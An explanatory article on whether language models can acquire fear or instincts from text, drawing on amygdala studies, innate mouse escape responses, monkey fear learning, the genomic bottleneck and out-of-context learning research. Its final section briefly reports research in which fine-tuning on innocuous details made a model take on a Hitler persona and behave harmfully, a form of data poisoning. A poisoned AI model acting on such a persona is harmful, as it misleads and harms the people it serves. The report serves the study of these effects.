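# Can language models acquire instincts or innate fear from text?

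## How does having a fear differ from knowing about it?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues by training on a very large body of mostly human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People put much of what they know into writing, and a model can learn a good part of it. But people also have reflexes, drives, bodily skills and a readiness to fear certain dangers, which they didn't get from reading. Some of these are inherited, and others come from having a body and using it. Researchers disagree about whether a model can acquire any of these from text, and about whether some other kind of training could supply a substitute.

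A language model can explain why people flinch at snakes. It can describe the racing heart, give the usual evolutionary explanation, and add that people often flinch before they have worked out whether they are looking at a snake or a stick. None of this shows whether a snake triggers a state in the model that corresponds to flinching and changes what the model does next, regardless of what it says about snakes.

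### How developers make a language model

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The hiker saw the snake and", a trained model gives "froze" a fairly high probability and "photosynthesis" a tiny one. The computation uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

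Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it. Its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in rules about grammar or snakes. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It will continue a horror story with more horror and a zoology exam with answers.

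In pretraining, a model can fail only by predicting badly. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a reward, such as when code passes its tests. Many models now learn from images and sound as well, though writing remains the main material.

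### Knowledge, dispositions and instincts

Declarative knowledge is information that one can state or reason with. A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, regardless of what one knows or says about it. For example, someone who jumps at loud bangs still has that disposition after reading a book on acoustics. An instinct is a disposition that an animal develops without being taught, because natural selection shaped the genes behind it.

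People use "innate" more loosely. Some mean present at birth, which would exclude puberty. Others mean typical of the species, or hard for any upbringing to change. For fear, the relevant part of the idea is that an innate trait does not get its content from anything the individual has learned. By that standard, a language model has no innate fear of snakes, because its random starting parameters carry no information about snakes. It could still acquire a disposition during training. Many human fears, such as the fear of dentists, are also acquired and are still fears, so the absence of an instinct does not show the absence of a fear. How much of the human fear of snakes is inherited is a separate question that depends on evidence from infants and other animals.

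Having a fear means at least having a disposition, while knowing about a fear means having information. Most people have both, and the two occur separately only in unusual cases.

### Patients who have one without the other

The standard way to produce a fear in the laboratory is fear conditioning, which Phelps and LeDoux (2005) describe in *Contributions of the Amygdala to Emotion Processing*. An experimenter plays a neutral tone to a rat and follows it with an electric shock. After some pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its blood pressure, heart rate and stress hormones. A human in such an experiment can acquire a bodily reaction to the warning signal and can also learn, and report, that the signal precedes something unpleasant.

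Experimenters often measure the bodily side of fear through skin conductance. Sweat glands respond to arousal involuntarily, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity slightly better. *Phase-Synchronized Stimulus Presentation Augments Contingency Knowledge and Affective Evaluation* notes that researchers often treat this response as a measure of fear that doesn't require awareness and depends especially on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain.

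Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge relative to the amygdala*, used conditioning to compare three patients with rare brain damage. A patient who had lost the amygdala on both sides developed no skin response to the sights or sounds that preceded an unpleasant event, but could say which ones they were. Another patient had lost both hippocampi, neighbouring structures that the brain needs to form new memories of facts and events. This patient developed the skin response but could not report which sights or sounds preceded the event. The third patient, who had damage to both the amygdala and the hippocampus, acquired neither the skin response nor the facts.

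The hippocampal patient, who had the bodily response without the facts, matters as much as the amygdala patient, who showed the opposite pattern. The hippocampal patient's results rule out the possibility that the bodily response is simply harder to learn and that any damaged brain would lose it first. The amygdala patient's results alone would have left that possibility open. Phelps and LeDoux conclude that the brain has more than one system for learning about emotional events and expressing what it learns.

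These findings call for caution, partly because Bechara and colleagues had only one patient for each pattern. Phelps and LeDoux also warn that such damage almost always reaches other structures, and that patients are often tested years later, when the brain may have found ways to compensate. In healthy people, skin conductance may partly depend on what the person knows. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, found a conditioned skin response only in the 16 healthy participants who had noticed which stimulus predicted the unpleasant event, and not in the 18 who had not. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found the opposite. The startle reflex seems to depend less on such knowledge, and Sevenster and colleagues report that conditioning it did not require awareness. The separation between knowing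 and reacting probably holds, but skin conductance alone is weak evidence for it.

A woman known as S.M. has lost the amygdala on both sides but scores in the normal range on tests of intelligence, memory and language. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, took her to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she "hates" snakes and spiders and tries to avoid them. Yet she went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its flicking tongue. Her fear never rose above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her that they were not safe, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she knew to be dangerous,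 she said she was curious.

The same researchers took her through a haunted house, where she led a group of strangers around the dark corners, reported no fear, and frightened one of the actors by poking him in the head. They showed her ten frightening film clips, which she found entertaining, though she remarked that most people would probably be scared. Over three months, she rated her feelings 156 times, at random moments of the day, using a list of 50 emotion words. She always gave "afraid", "scared" and "fearful" the lowest possible rating, while her ratings for other basic emotions varied.

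Her remark about the films suggests that she understood the concept of fear, or could at least predict when others would feel it. But her remark about hating snakes gave no clue to how she would behave in front of one. When a language model produces the sentence "I would be terrified", that is the same kind of evidence. The sentence may or may not reflect a disposition, and finding out requires evidence other than the model's descriptions of itself.

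Not everyone with amygdala damage like S.M.'s resembles her. The review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites another amygdala patient who expresses a normal range of emotion, and infant monkeys with amygdala lesions that showed more fear than usual in social encounters. Her case therefore does not establish that fear sits in the amygdala. It does show that a person can talk sensibly about fear while lacking the reactions, which is what matters for the comparison with models.

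S.M. could still feel fear. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) asked her and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of gas containing 35 percent carbon dioxide. Normal air contains less than one percent, and the body responds to a surge of carbon dioxide as it would to suffocation. S.M. began to gasp and wave her hand, and after fourteen seconds she cried out for help, according to Science News' *Nothing to fear but suffocation*. All three women panicked, compared with three of twelve healthy participants, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). The women said the sensations were completely new to them.

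The pattern was reversed before the breath, when many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts sped up, while the three patients showed no fear. Feinstein now interprets the two results to mean that signs of danger from the outside world pass through the amygdala, while signs from inside the body can start a panic without it. Part of the team had expected the patients to react less to carbon dioxide, because in mice the amygdala itself detects the gas. But Feinstein and colleagues had already suggested in 2011 that alarms from inside the body probably start in the brainstem. The researchers also suggest that an intact amygdala normally suppresses panic, but three patients are limited evidence for this.

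S.M. had words for fear and could use them, but snakes did not frighten her. Inhaling carbon dioxide did, because it changed her blood, and receptors that detected the change signaled her brain. A language model has no blood or such receptors, however many descriptions of suffocation it has read, so it cannot become afraid in this way unless somebody builds a replacement for them.

### Fear against belief

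People can also feel fear while believing they are safe, and this doesn't require brain damage. In a 2008 paper, "Alief and Belief", the philosopher Tamar Gendler discussed the glass-floored walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would hardly step onto it, yet many of them tremble. Gendler argued that belief cannot be what makes them tremble, because belief responds to evidence and they have excellent evidence that they are safe. She called the cause "alief", a habitual or inborn bundle of an impression (a long drop), a feeling (alarm) and an urge (get back), which the sight of the place triggers directly.

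Some philosophers doubt that this bundle is a single kind of mental state, and prefer to describe it in terms of impressions, feelings and habits that psychology already recognises. Whatever we call the reaction, S.M. lacked it despite having the knowledge, and the visitor on the glass still has it despite knowing the glass is safe. These cases suggest that we could, in principle, test a model by telling it convincingly that a threat is harmless. If its cautious behaviour then disappeared completely, the behaviour would look like an inference from what it had read. If some of the caution remained, that would look more like alief, though the model might also have failed to use the new information.

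### What is fear?

Scientists disagree about what fear is, which makes it harder to say whether a model could have a fear. Adolphs (2013) reports in *The Biology of Fear* that some researchers regard fear as a psychological construct, not something for science to discover, while others refuse to apply the word to animals because nobody can know what an animal feels. Studies of rodents find highly specific brain circuits for fear, but human brain imaging seems to suggest the opposite. Three positions in this dispute have different implications for a model that learns only from text.

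Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who worked largely on animals, held that fear is an inherited circuit. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species affective neuroscience decoding of the primal affective experiences of humans*, set out a framework of seven core emotional systems that all mammals share. He capitalized their names to distinguish them from the everyday words, so FEAR refers to a system deep in the brain. On this view, the raw feeling comes with the system, in rats as in people, and learning mostly attaches it to new triggers. This gives reason to doubt that a program could acquire fear from text, because it can learn to produce reports of terror and accounts of flight without having anything that functions like the system behind them in humans. Under Panksepp's view, a program might still develop a working imitation of the system because doing so helps it predict such writing. But the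 imitation would have a different origin and different parts, and on his account it would not necessarily come with the feeling.

Joseph LeDoux, whose work on rats did much to make the amygdala famous, distinguishes the brain circuits that detect threats and organise defence from the conscious experience of being afraid, though the word "fear" is used for both. When Nature (2013) asked him about the carbon dioxide study, he saw plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to responses to threat but "very little evidence that it generates the conscious experience of fear." In his view, the experience arises when higher brain regions interpret the situation, including the fact that one is in danger oneself. The two also need separate investigations in a language model, though people tend to run only one. Experiments on a model's mechanisms and behaviour can test whether it has something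 like a defensive reaction, but finding one would not settle whether the model consciously feels afraid. Words might well supply concepts for the interpretation LeDoux describes, such as danger, self and death, but they would not supply a defensive circuit whose activity could be interpreted.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, goes further and doubts that fear has a circuit of its own. In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes* she reads the long study of S.M. as a series of corrections to the idea that it has. The amygdala, she says there, "is not necessary to experience or perceive fear"; it works more like a sentinel for learning about threat and reward. On her theory the brain is always making sense of signals from the body, a sense known as interoception, and it does so with concepts that a person picks up from experience, from a culture and in part from language. A pounding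 heart becomes fear in one setting and excitement in another. (S.M. herself compared the haunted house to a rollercoaster.)

Barrett's view allows words the largest role, because it makes a learned concept one of the ingredients of the emotion, and a model can get a concept of fear from reading. But the concept serves to sort and manage what goes on in a body, so a learner without a body would have nothing to apply it to. Her theory therefore does not make text sufficient for fear either, though the doubt is about missing sensations rather than a missing circuit.

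The disagreement about feeling is still unresolved. The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck* argues for studying processes that animals and humans share, whether or not these processes ever become conscious. This approach is useful for a question about machines because researchers can look for a fear-like state without first deciding who is right about feeling.

### Marks of an emotional state

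The most useful tool of this kind comes from *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014). Anderson and Adolphs wanted to study emotion in animals as remote from humans as flies, which cannot report anything and have no amygdala. They proposed recognising emotional states by four general properties, called emotion primitives, that hold for fear, anger and other emotions in any species.

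- **Scalability.** The state comes in degrees, and a stronger threat produces more of it.
- **Valence.** The state is good or bad, something to seek or to get away from. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports broad agreement that this is the defining feature of emotions, moods and related states.
- **Persistence.** The state outlasts the thing that set it off.
- **Generalisation.** The state carries over to other behaviour, so that a frightened animal also eats, explores or fights differently.

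A knee-jerk reflex shows little or no scalability, persistence, generalisation or valence. It follows the tap and then ends. The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018) recounts how researchers measured the first three properties in flies reacting to a dark shape moving overhead. These properties distinguish the fly's internal state from a simple reflex. The measurements did not include valence, which is arguably the hardest of the four to establish from outside, since moving away from something need not mean that it feels bad to the animal or is bad for it.

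The primitives make the question testable in a language model. One can check whether a graver threat in the prompt changes the model's behaviour more, whether the change lasts after the conversation turns to something harmless, and whether it affects an unrelated task.

Behaviour alone proves less in a model than in a fly, for two reasons. A model usually works from the whole conversation each time it produces a token, so what looks like a lasting mood may be a fresh reaction to a threat from ten messages ago. A model, unlike a fly, has also learned from human writing, which already displays all four marks. A character in a novel who hears footsteps stays tense for pages, snaps at a friend and cannot eat. A model that has learned to continue novels will write this correctly whether or not it does anything more than keep track of what frightened characters do. Examining a model's internal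 activity helps, and researchers have begun to do this with emotion vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to emotion concepts.

Even a state that met all four criteria would leave two questions open. One is where the disposition came from. Flies respond to shadows because flies that didn't left fewer descendants, and a conditioned rat responds because of past shocks. A model's cautious response to the word "snake" might come from millions of sentences by frightened people, from a developer who rewarded caution, or from an instruction to play a part. Knowing the origin helps predict when the response will appear and what would make it go away.

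The other question is whether whatever has the fear also has something at stake. In animals, fear helps protect the body, health and offspring. Feinstein and colleagues report that S.M., who has very little fear, has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them, and that attackers have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint and her life has been in danger more than once. She has a great deal to lose but little fear to protect her. A model might turn out to be in the opposite position, with a state that is graded, lasting and far-reaching but no body, health or offspring for it to protect.

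## How does evolution give an animal a fear it was never taught?

A laboratory mouse that has never met a hawk will run for shelter or freeze if a dark disc appears on a screen above it and quickly grows, as a diving bird's silhouette would. The neuroscientists Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister described this response in 2013, and their procedure, the looming test, has become a common way to study instinctive fear. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* lists zebrafish and locusts among the other animals that react to it.

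The response depends on where the disc appears. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* reports that mice fled to a refuge in 42 of 56 trials when the disc grew overhead, and typically started to run within half a second. When the same disc grew on a screen beside them, they fled in 36 of 68 trials and took about four times as long to start. This makes sense if the response evolved as a defence against birds. The response also varies between mice. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* reports that, among 58 mice that had never seen the disc before, some ran first and then froze, while others froze at once.

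The fastest reactions begin after about 250 milliseconds, according to the review *The neural circuits of innate fear*, which leaves time for very little processing. Signals travel from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives most of the signals from a mouse's eyes. Neurons there excite the periaqueductal gray, a nearby region that triggers the escape. In 2018 Dominic Evans and colleagues found that the connection between the two regions acts as a threshold, so the mouse runs only if enough activity builds up in the colliculus. All this can happen without the visual cortex, which mammals use for more complex vision.

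The response is innate, but mice don't have it from birth. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days did not run from the disc, though some froze. Their eyes had opened only a few days earlier, and they still moved slowly. The genes direct the growth of a circuit that takes time to mature.

### How a mouse learns to ignore the disc

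Experience can also weaken an instinct. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) studied how mice learn that the disc is harmless. Mice that can reach a shelter often keep fleeing even after seeing the disc many times over several sessions, perhaps because they never find out that nothing would have happened if they had stayed. The researchers therefore blocked the way to the shelter and showed the mice a series of discs, starting with faint ones and increasing the contrast. After they removed the barrier, the mice rarely fled, even from the darkest disc.

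To find out where this learning takes place, the researchers genetically altered neurons in mice so that they could use light to switch off parts of the brain at chosen moments. When they switched off certain higher visual areas of the cortex, untrained mice still ran as usual. Mice failed to learn if these areas were switched off during training, but if the areas were switched off only after training, the mice went on ignoring the disc. So a mouse needs these areas to learn, but stores what it has learned somewhere else.

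At least part of the learned change is in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small region whose neurons mostly inhibit other neurons, including those in the superior colliculus. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, that stimulating this region abolishes the escape. Mederos and colleagues found that neurons there that receive input from the higher visual areas respond more strongly to the disc after training, because their neighbours inhibit them less. When the researchers silenced the region in trained mice, the mice ran again, but only while the silencing lasted. The escape circuit therefore still works in a trained mouse, but learning has increased the inhibition that suppresses it. Many of the groups had only six or seven mice, though several methods gave consistent results.

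In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, mice also reacted less after many harmless discs, and activity in the superior colliculus and periaqueductal gray fell. When the researchers then paired the disc with an electric shock, the defensive behaviour quickly returned, but the activity in those two regions did not. The behaviour now depended on a group of neurons in the hippocampus that the original response had not needed. The mice therefore reacted defensively to the disc first from instinct and later from memory, and anyone who watched only their behaviour could have mistaken the second reaction for the first.

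### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes but not flowers

It is much less clear what people inherit when they fear snakes. This fear is common, while few people fear guns or electrical outlets, which are at least as likely to hurt them. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people inherit a readiness to acquire the fear quickly, rather than the fear itself. On this view, which became known as preparedness or prepared learning, the readiness spread because ancestors who needed only one scare to learn about snakes left more descendants than those who needed several.

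The idea is hard to test on adults. Arne Öhman and colleagues gave volunteers electric shocks while showing them pictures of either snakes and spiders or flowers and mushrooms. Once the shocks stopped, the skin responses to snakes and spiders took longer to fade. But some attempts to repeat the result failed, and the difference could have come from the stories about snakes that every volunteer had grown up with.

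Most monkeys raised in a laboratory show no fear of snakes, whereas monkeys from the wild do, but the laboratory monkeys quickly learn the fear by watching a frightened monkey. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether they would learn to fear any object this way. They filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to snakes, then edited the film so that the same behaviour appeared to be a reaction to a toy snake in one version and to silk flowers in the other.

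Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched either the snake version or the flower version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after, the experimenters placed a treat behind an open box, so that a monkey had to reach over whatever was in the box to get it. At first all the monkeys reached quickly over toy snakes or flowers. After the videos, those that had seen the snake version took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a wooden block, and showed more signs of distress, such as retreating to the back of the cage or grimacing. Those that had seen the flower version reached over the flowers as quickly as before. Another 20 monkeys watched similar films with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, and learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit, so looking like an animal isn't enough for an object to become feared this way.

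The monkeys had trouble connecting flowers with fear, but they could learn about flowers in other ways. Cook and Mineka had checked this in a companion experiment that made flowers a signal for food, and monkeys learned about them roughly as fast as about toy snakes.

This is strong evidence that the monkeys' inheritance affects what they learn to fear, but weaker evidence about why. Cook and Mineka acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of snakes preying on rhesus monkeys, and even less of crocodiles doing so, though India, where the species evolved, has many venomous snakes. They also could not say which feature the monkeys responded to, since a rubber snake does not slither or smell like a real one. Every display of fear the monkeys watched was originally a reaction to a snake, so something in the frightened monkeys' gaze or posture may have suited a snake better than a flower,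 although that would not easily explain why the monkeys also learned to fear the crocodile.

A language model also encounters snakes only through the reactions of others, but it starts without the monkeys' inherited bias.

### Do human infants fear snakes?

Two theories go further than prepared learning. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed that mammals have an evolved "fear module", a dedicated circuit centred on the amygdala that responds automatically to dangers that mattered in evolution and is largely outside conscious control. In 2006 the anthropologist Lynne Isbell proposed the snake detection theory, which holds that snakes were among the first serious predators of primates and that the need to spot them helped shape primate vision. In 2013 Quan Van Le and colleagues recorded neurons in two macaques' pulvinars, a brain region that handles visual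 signals. Many of these neurons responded faster and more strongly to pictures of snakes than to faces, hands or geometric shapes.

Isbell's theory is mainly about seeing, and an animal can be very good at spotting something without being afraid of it. Studies of human infants have the same difficulty. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue (2009) showed infants films of snakes and of other animals. Infants of nine to ten months did not react differently to the snakes. In a second experiment, with infants from seven to eighteen months, the films came with a human voice that sounded either frightened or happy. The infants looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, and the voice made no such difference for other animals. With still photographs the effect disappeared, so the snake's movement seems to matter. (The toy snakes that frightened the monkeys did not move, which suggests that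 the two experiments may not have measured the same thing.)

Pupils widen with arousal. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues (2017) found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more when they saw pictures of spiders than of flowers, and more for snakes than for fish. Infants of that age have had little chance to learn about spiders. The researchers interpreted this as support for the idea that humans evolved a readiness to develop these fears.

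LoBue later became one of the main critics of the idea that infants fear snakes, spiders and heights. In a 2019 review, she and Karen Adolph argued that researchers had too readily taken attention and arousal as evidence of fear. Infants are quick to look at snakes, and their pupils widen when they do, but interest also draws people's gaze and widens their pupils. Infants who can move freely often approach supposedly frightening things, and they avoid a steep drop without seeming upset. LoBue and Adolph concluded that people who have these fears develop them through experience.

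The objection is stronger against an inborn fear of snakes than against prepared learning, which doesn't require infants to be afraid. A mouse inherits its whole reaction to the looming disc, from trigger to escape. Primates probably inherit only a tendency to notice snakes and to readily associate them with the alarm of others. The fear itself seems to require at least one learning experience, since laboratory monkeys reached calmly over toy snakes until they had watched another monkey panic.

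### How much can a genome hold?

The genes must carry whatever an animal inherits this way, whether it is a complete reaction or only a bias. DNA has four chemical letters, so each position, or base pair, can hold 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs (*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives 3.2 billion), so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

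A human brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Listing them all would mean identifying the neuron at the far end of each one, which takes some 36 bits because there are about 86 billion neurons to choose from. The list would fill about 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even without the strength of each connection. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate a gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates six or more for the brain. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, however, has ample room for a table of the connections among its 302 neurons. The table needs about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold up to 200 million.

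The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in a 2019 paper, "A Critique of Pure Learning". He argued that animals owe much of their ability to evolved wiring and learn less than AI researchers tend to assume. In his lecture slides, Zador contrasts animals' reliance on innate structure with AI's reliance mainly on learning.

The bottleneck limits the total amount of information in the genome. A detector for dark shapes that grow overhead might need very little of it, and 0.75 gigabytes has room for many such detectors, so we can't infer from the genome's size whether people inherit a fear of snakes. But the genome is small enough that it must specify most of the brain by general rules. For example, the short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Under another kind of rule, a growing nerve fibre connects to cells that carry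 a certain molecule on their surface. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model in machine learning, which stores a compressed description and produces a somewhat different result each time.

Simple rules explain repetitive structures well, but it is harder to see how they could produce a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of foxes. Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial neural networks to test whether a small set of rules could carry such specific abilities. They trained a large network on a task such as recognising handwritten digits and labelled each of its neurons with a string of binary digits. A much smaller network, which represented the genome, learned to output the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels. The researchers then rebuilt the large network from these outputs, trained it a little more, updated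 the small network to match, and repeated the cycle. They measured innate ability as the rebuilt network's performance before any further training.

In mathematical terms, they looked for a genome G that makes the following quantity small:

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

E₀ is the rebuilt network's error before training, H is the amount of information in the genome, and λ sets the penalty for a larger genome. In practice, the researchers fixed the genome's size and minimised the error.

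The rebuilt network recognised 94 percent of digits without further training when the genome was 322 times smaller than the network. A fully trained network recognised 98 percent, and guessing would get 10 percent. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, the rebuilt network still recognised 79 percent. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network rebuilt from a genome 92 times smaller scored 76 percent, compared with 89 percent after full training. In a video game about shooting down enemy ships, performance stayed close to its best with genomes up to about 3,500 times smaller.

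Compression sometimes improved the result as well. A simulated cheetah that learned to run from scratch often found odd ways to move forward, such as tumbling or sliding on its back. Networks rebuilt from a genome about a fifth of their size ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, these networks did badly at first but adapted faster than uncompressed ones. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that a small genome favours simple solutions that also work elsewhere. But a genome evolved for recognising digits slowed learning to recognise clothes. On the photographs, the inherited start put networks ahead at the beginning but didn't make them learn faster.

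The simulation shows that a short description can encode a specific ability, but not how evolution finds such a description. The small network copied what the large one had learned, whereas animals do not write what they learn into their genes. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that natural selection could reach a similar result more slowly, by favouring animals that start out closer to the useful behaviour. The compression also falls far short of the factor of 600,000 calculated above, although their method should compress larger networks more. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to networks made of modules, and notes that evolution can duplicate a module and adapt the copy to a new behaviour.

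### From a simple cue to a learned concept

Even a genome with unlimited capacity would have trouble encoding some fears, such as the fear of death. The escape from a looming disc begins with cells in the retina that grow in much the same place in every mouse, so genes can wire those cells to the ones that start the escape. But a child builds the concept of death over years, and the neurons that end up representing it probably differ from one brain to the next. Genes would have to specify, before birth, a connection to a representation that doesn't exist yet and has no fixed location.

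In the LessWrong post *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) compares the genome's position with that of engineers who want an AI to care about trees. Before training, the engineers cannot know where in the network the concept of a tree will form, so they cannot write a program that looks it up. Turner concludes that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death, or detect that someone is thinking about family, status or cheating. In his view, genes can hardwire responses to things the senses pick up directly, such as a cute face, and everything else must develop from these simple circuits and learning.

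Turner doubts that concepts form in predictable places, even relative to one another, because people blind from birth organise their brains very differently. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people represent the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others too. He put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 percent. These figures are his own estimates, not measurements.

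Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher who writes about the brain, accepts the problem but focuses more on how the brain gets around it. His 2022 series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" divides the brain into a part that learns nearly everything from scratch, including the cortex, and a part that the genes largely specify, including the brainstem and hypothalamus. The second part has its own crude senses. Suppose the brainstem reacts to a small scuttling shape by setting off an alarm. The learning part, which represents the situation in much more detail, learns to predict when the alarm will come. After a few encounters, the thought of a spider is enough to trigger it. The genes therefore don't need to locate the concept of a spider, because learning connects that concept to the alarm they supply.

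Some readers of Turner's post objected along similar lines. One pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to the first suitable moving thing it sees. A crude detector is good enough because that thing is usually the mother, though the bird can end up following a human instead. Another argued that evolution regulated hunger and other bodily states long before complex brains existed, so newer parts of the brain could take their goals from signals inside the body. Turner found much of this reasonable, but doubted that it explained love for one's family. A third reader argued that if the visual system pays extra attention to snake-like shapes, an ordinary fear system will connect them with danger more often, even if the genes don't encode a fear of snakes.

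Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "directly". Turner denies that genes can directly specify a link to a learned concept, while Byrnes describes how they can bring one about indirectly, through learning. An inherited link would appear in everyone, whatever their experience, but a learned link should depend on which experiences set off the alarm.

An experiment on mice supports the first step of Byrnes's account. In *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, Han, Suh and Han (2025) replaced the usual electric shock in fear conditioning with the looming disc. The mice formed lasting fear memories although nothing had hurt them, and they relied on a brain pathway that they did not need for learning from shocks. An animal can therefore learn to fear something new through an inherited alarm. It is harder to test whether such alarms can also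 produce a fear as abstract as the fear of death. If they can, people would inherit alarms for things like pain and suffocation, rather than a fear of death itself, and come to fear death after learning what it is.

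## Can a model learn more than its training text says?

A language model doesn't inherit fear responses like those of a mouse or a monkey, and almost everything it has after pretraining comes from text. The people who wrote that text had instincts and fears they seldom described in full, so it matters whether a model can learn things that no sentence states.

Some information is stated in a single document. A model can learn from a field guide that the adder is venomous, much as a reader does. Other information appears in no single document but follows from many of them together. Perhaps nobody has ever written down how long characters in thrillers stay nervous after hearing a noise, but it can be worked out from thousands of thrillers. A pattern of this kind is called latent structure. Finally, some facts have left no trace in any text, as would be true of the colour of a snake's eggs in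 a valley that nobody has visited.

### Working out an unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can find structure that is only implicit in their training data. They mostly used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, and fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further) on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples gave distances and compass directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". One put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. None identified the place as Paris or included anything about its country or food.

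A single distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another city adds a second circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third circle usually leaves only one of them. The researchers trained the model only on distances to cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that it could not just pick a near neighbour. They also added noise to the distances, in case the model had memorised the real figures.

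The model trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When the researchers asked which city a label such as "City 50337" stood for, it gave the right name 56 percent of the time, averaged across the five. It could also use what it had learned to choose a typical food, giving the right one an average probability of 57 percent, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

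When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, it essentially failed. So the model probably worked out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the puzzle when asked.

Another of their tests more closely resembles how a disposition might show up in writing. The model saw the results of individual coin tosses, but not how often the coin landed heads overall. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time, with 90 percent confidence, takes at least 122 tosses. For 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave. Similarly, someone who is afraid of dogs doesn't mention the fear in every letter, but it may affect how often dogs come up and what happens next.

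The method was unreliable. Results changed with the wording of the question, and in another test the model failed to learn some of the more complicated mathematical functions. The researchers had also built their datasets so that nearly every example was relevant, while in ordinary text the relevant sentences are scattered among millions of others. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, so newer models may well do better. But even the successes depended on earlier knowledge, because GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris from pretraining, and training on the distances only connected a new label to it.

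### Old bird names and the telegraph

Late in 2025, another group of researchers found that fine-tuning on harmless details could change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect they called weird generalization. In one experiment, they trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The paper's abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026).

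In another experiment, the training data consisted of 90 details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail was harmless, and they did not uniquely identify him. The model nevertheless adopted a Hitler persona and behaved harmfully on a wide range of subjects.

The old bird names fit at least two conclusions. The model could have learned to use old names for birds and stay modern otherwise, or to write like someone from the 19th century. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one conclusion over another that fits the same data. Pretraining probably supplied the bias here, because many writers in old books use old names for everything, and hardly any use them only for birds.

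Training on distances to the unnamed city gave the model a fact it could state, but training on bird names went further and changed how it behaved in situations that the training examples did not cover. Similarly, if a model has learned from pretraining how frightened narrators write, training it on a few of their habits might bring out the rest. This idea is an extrapolation from the bird and biography experiments and would need its own experiment.

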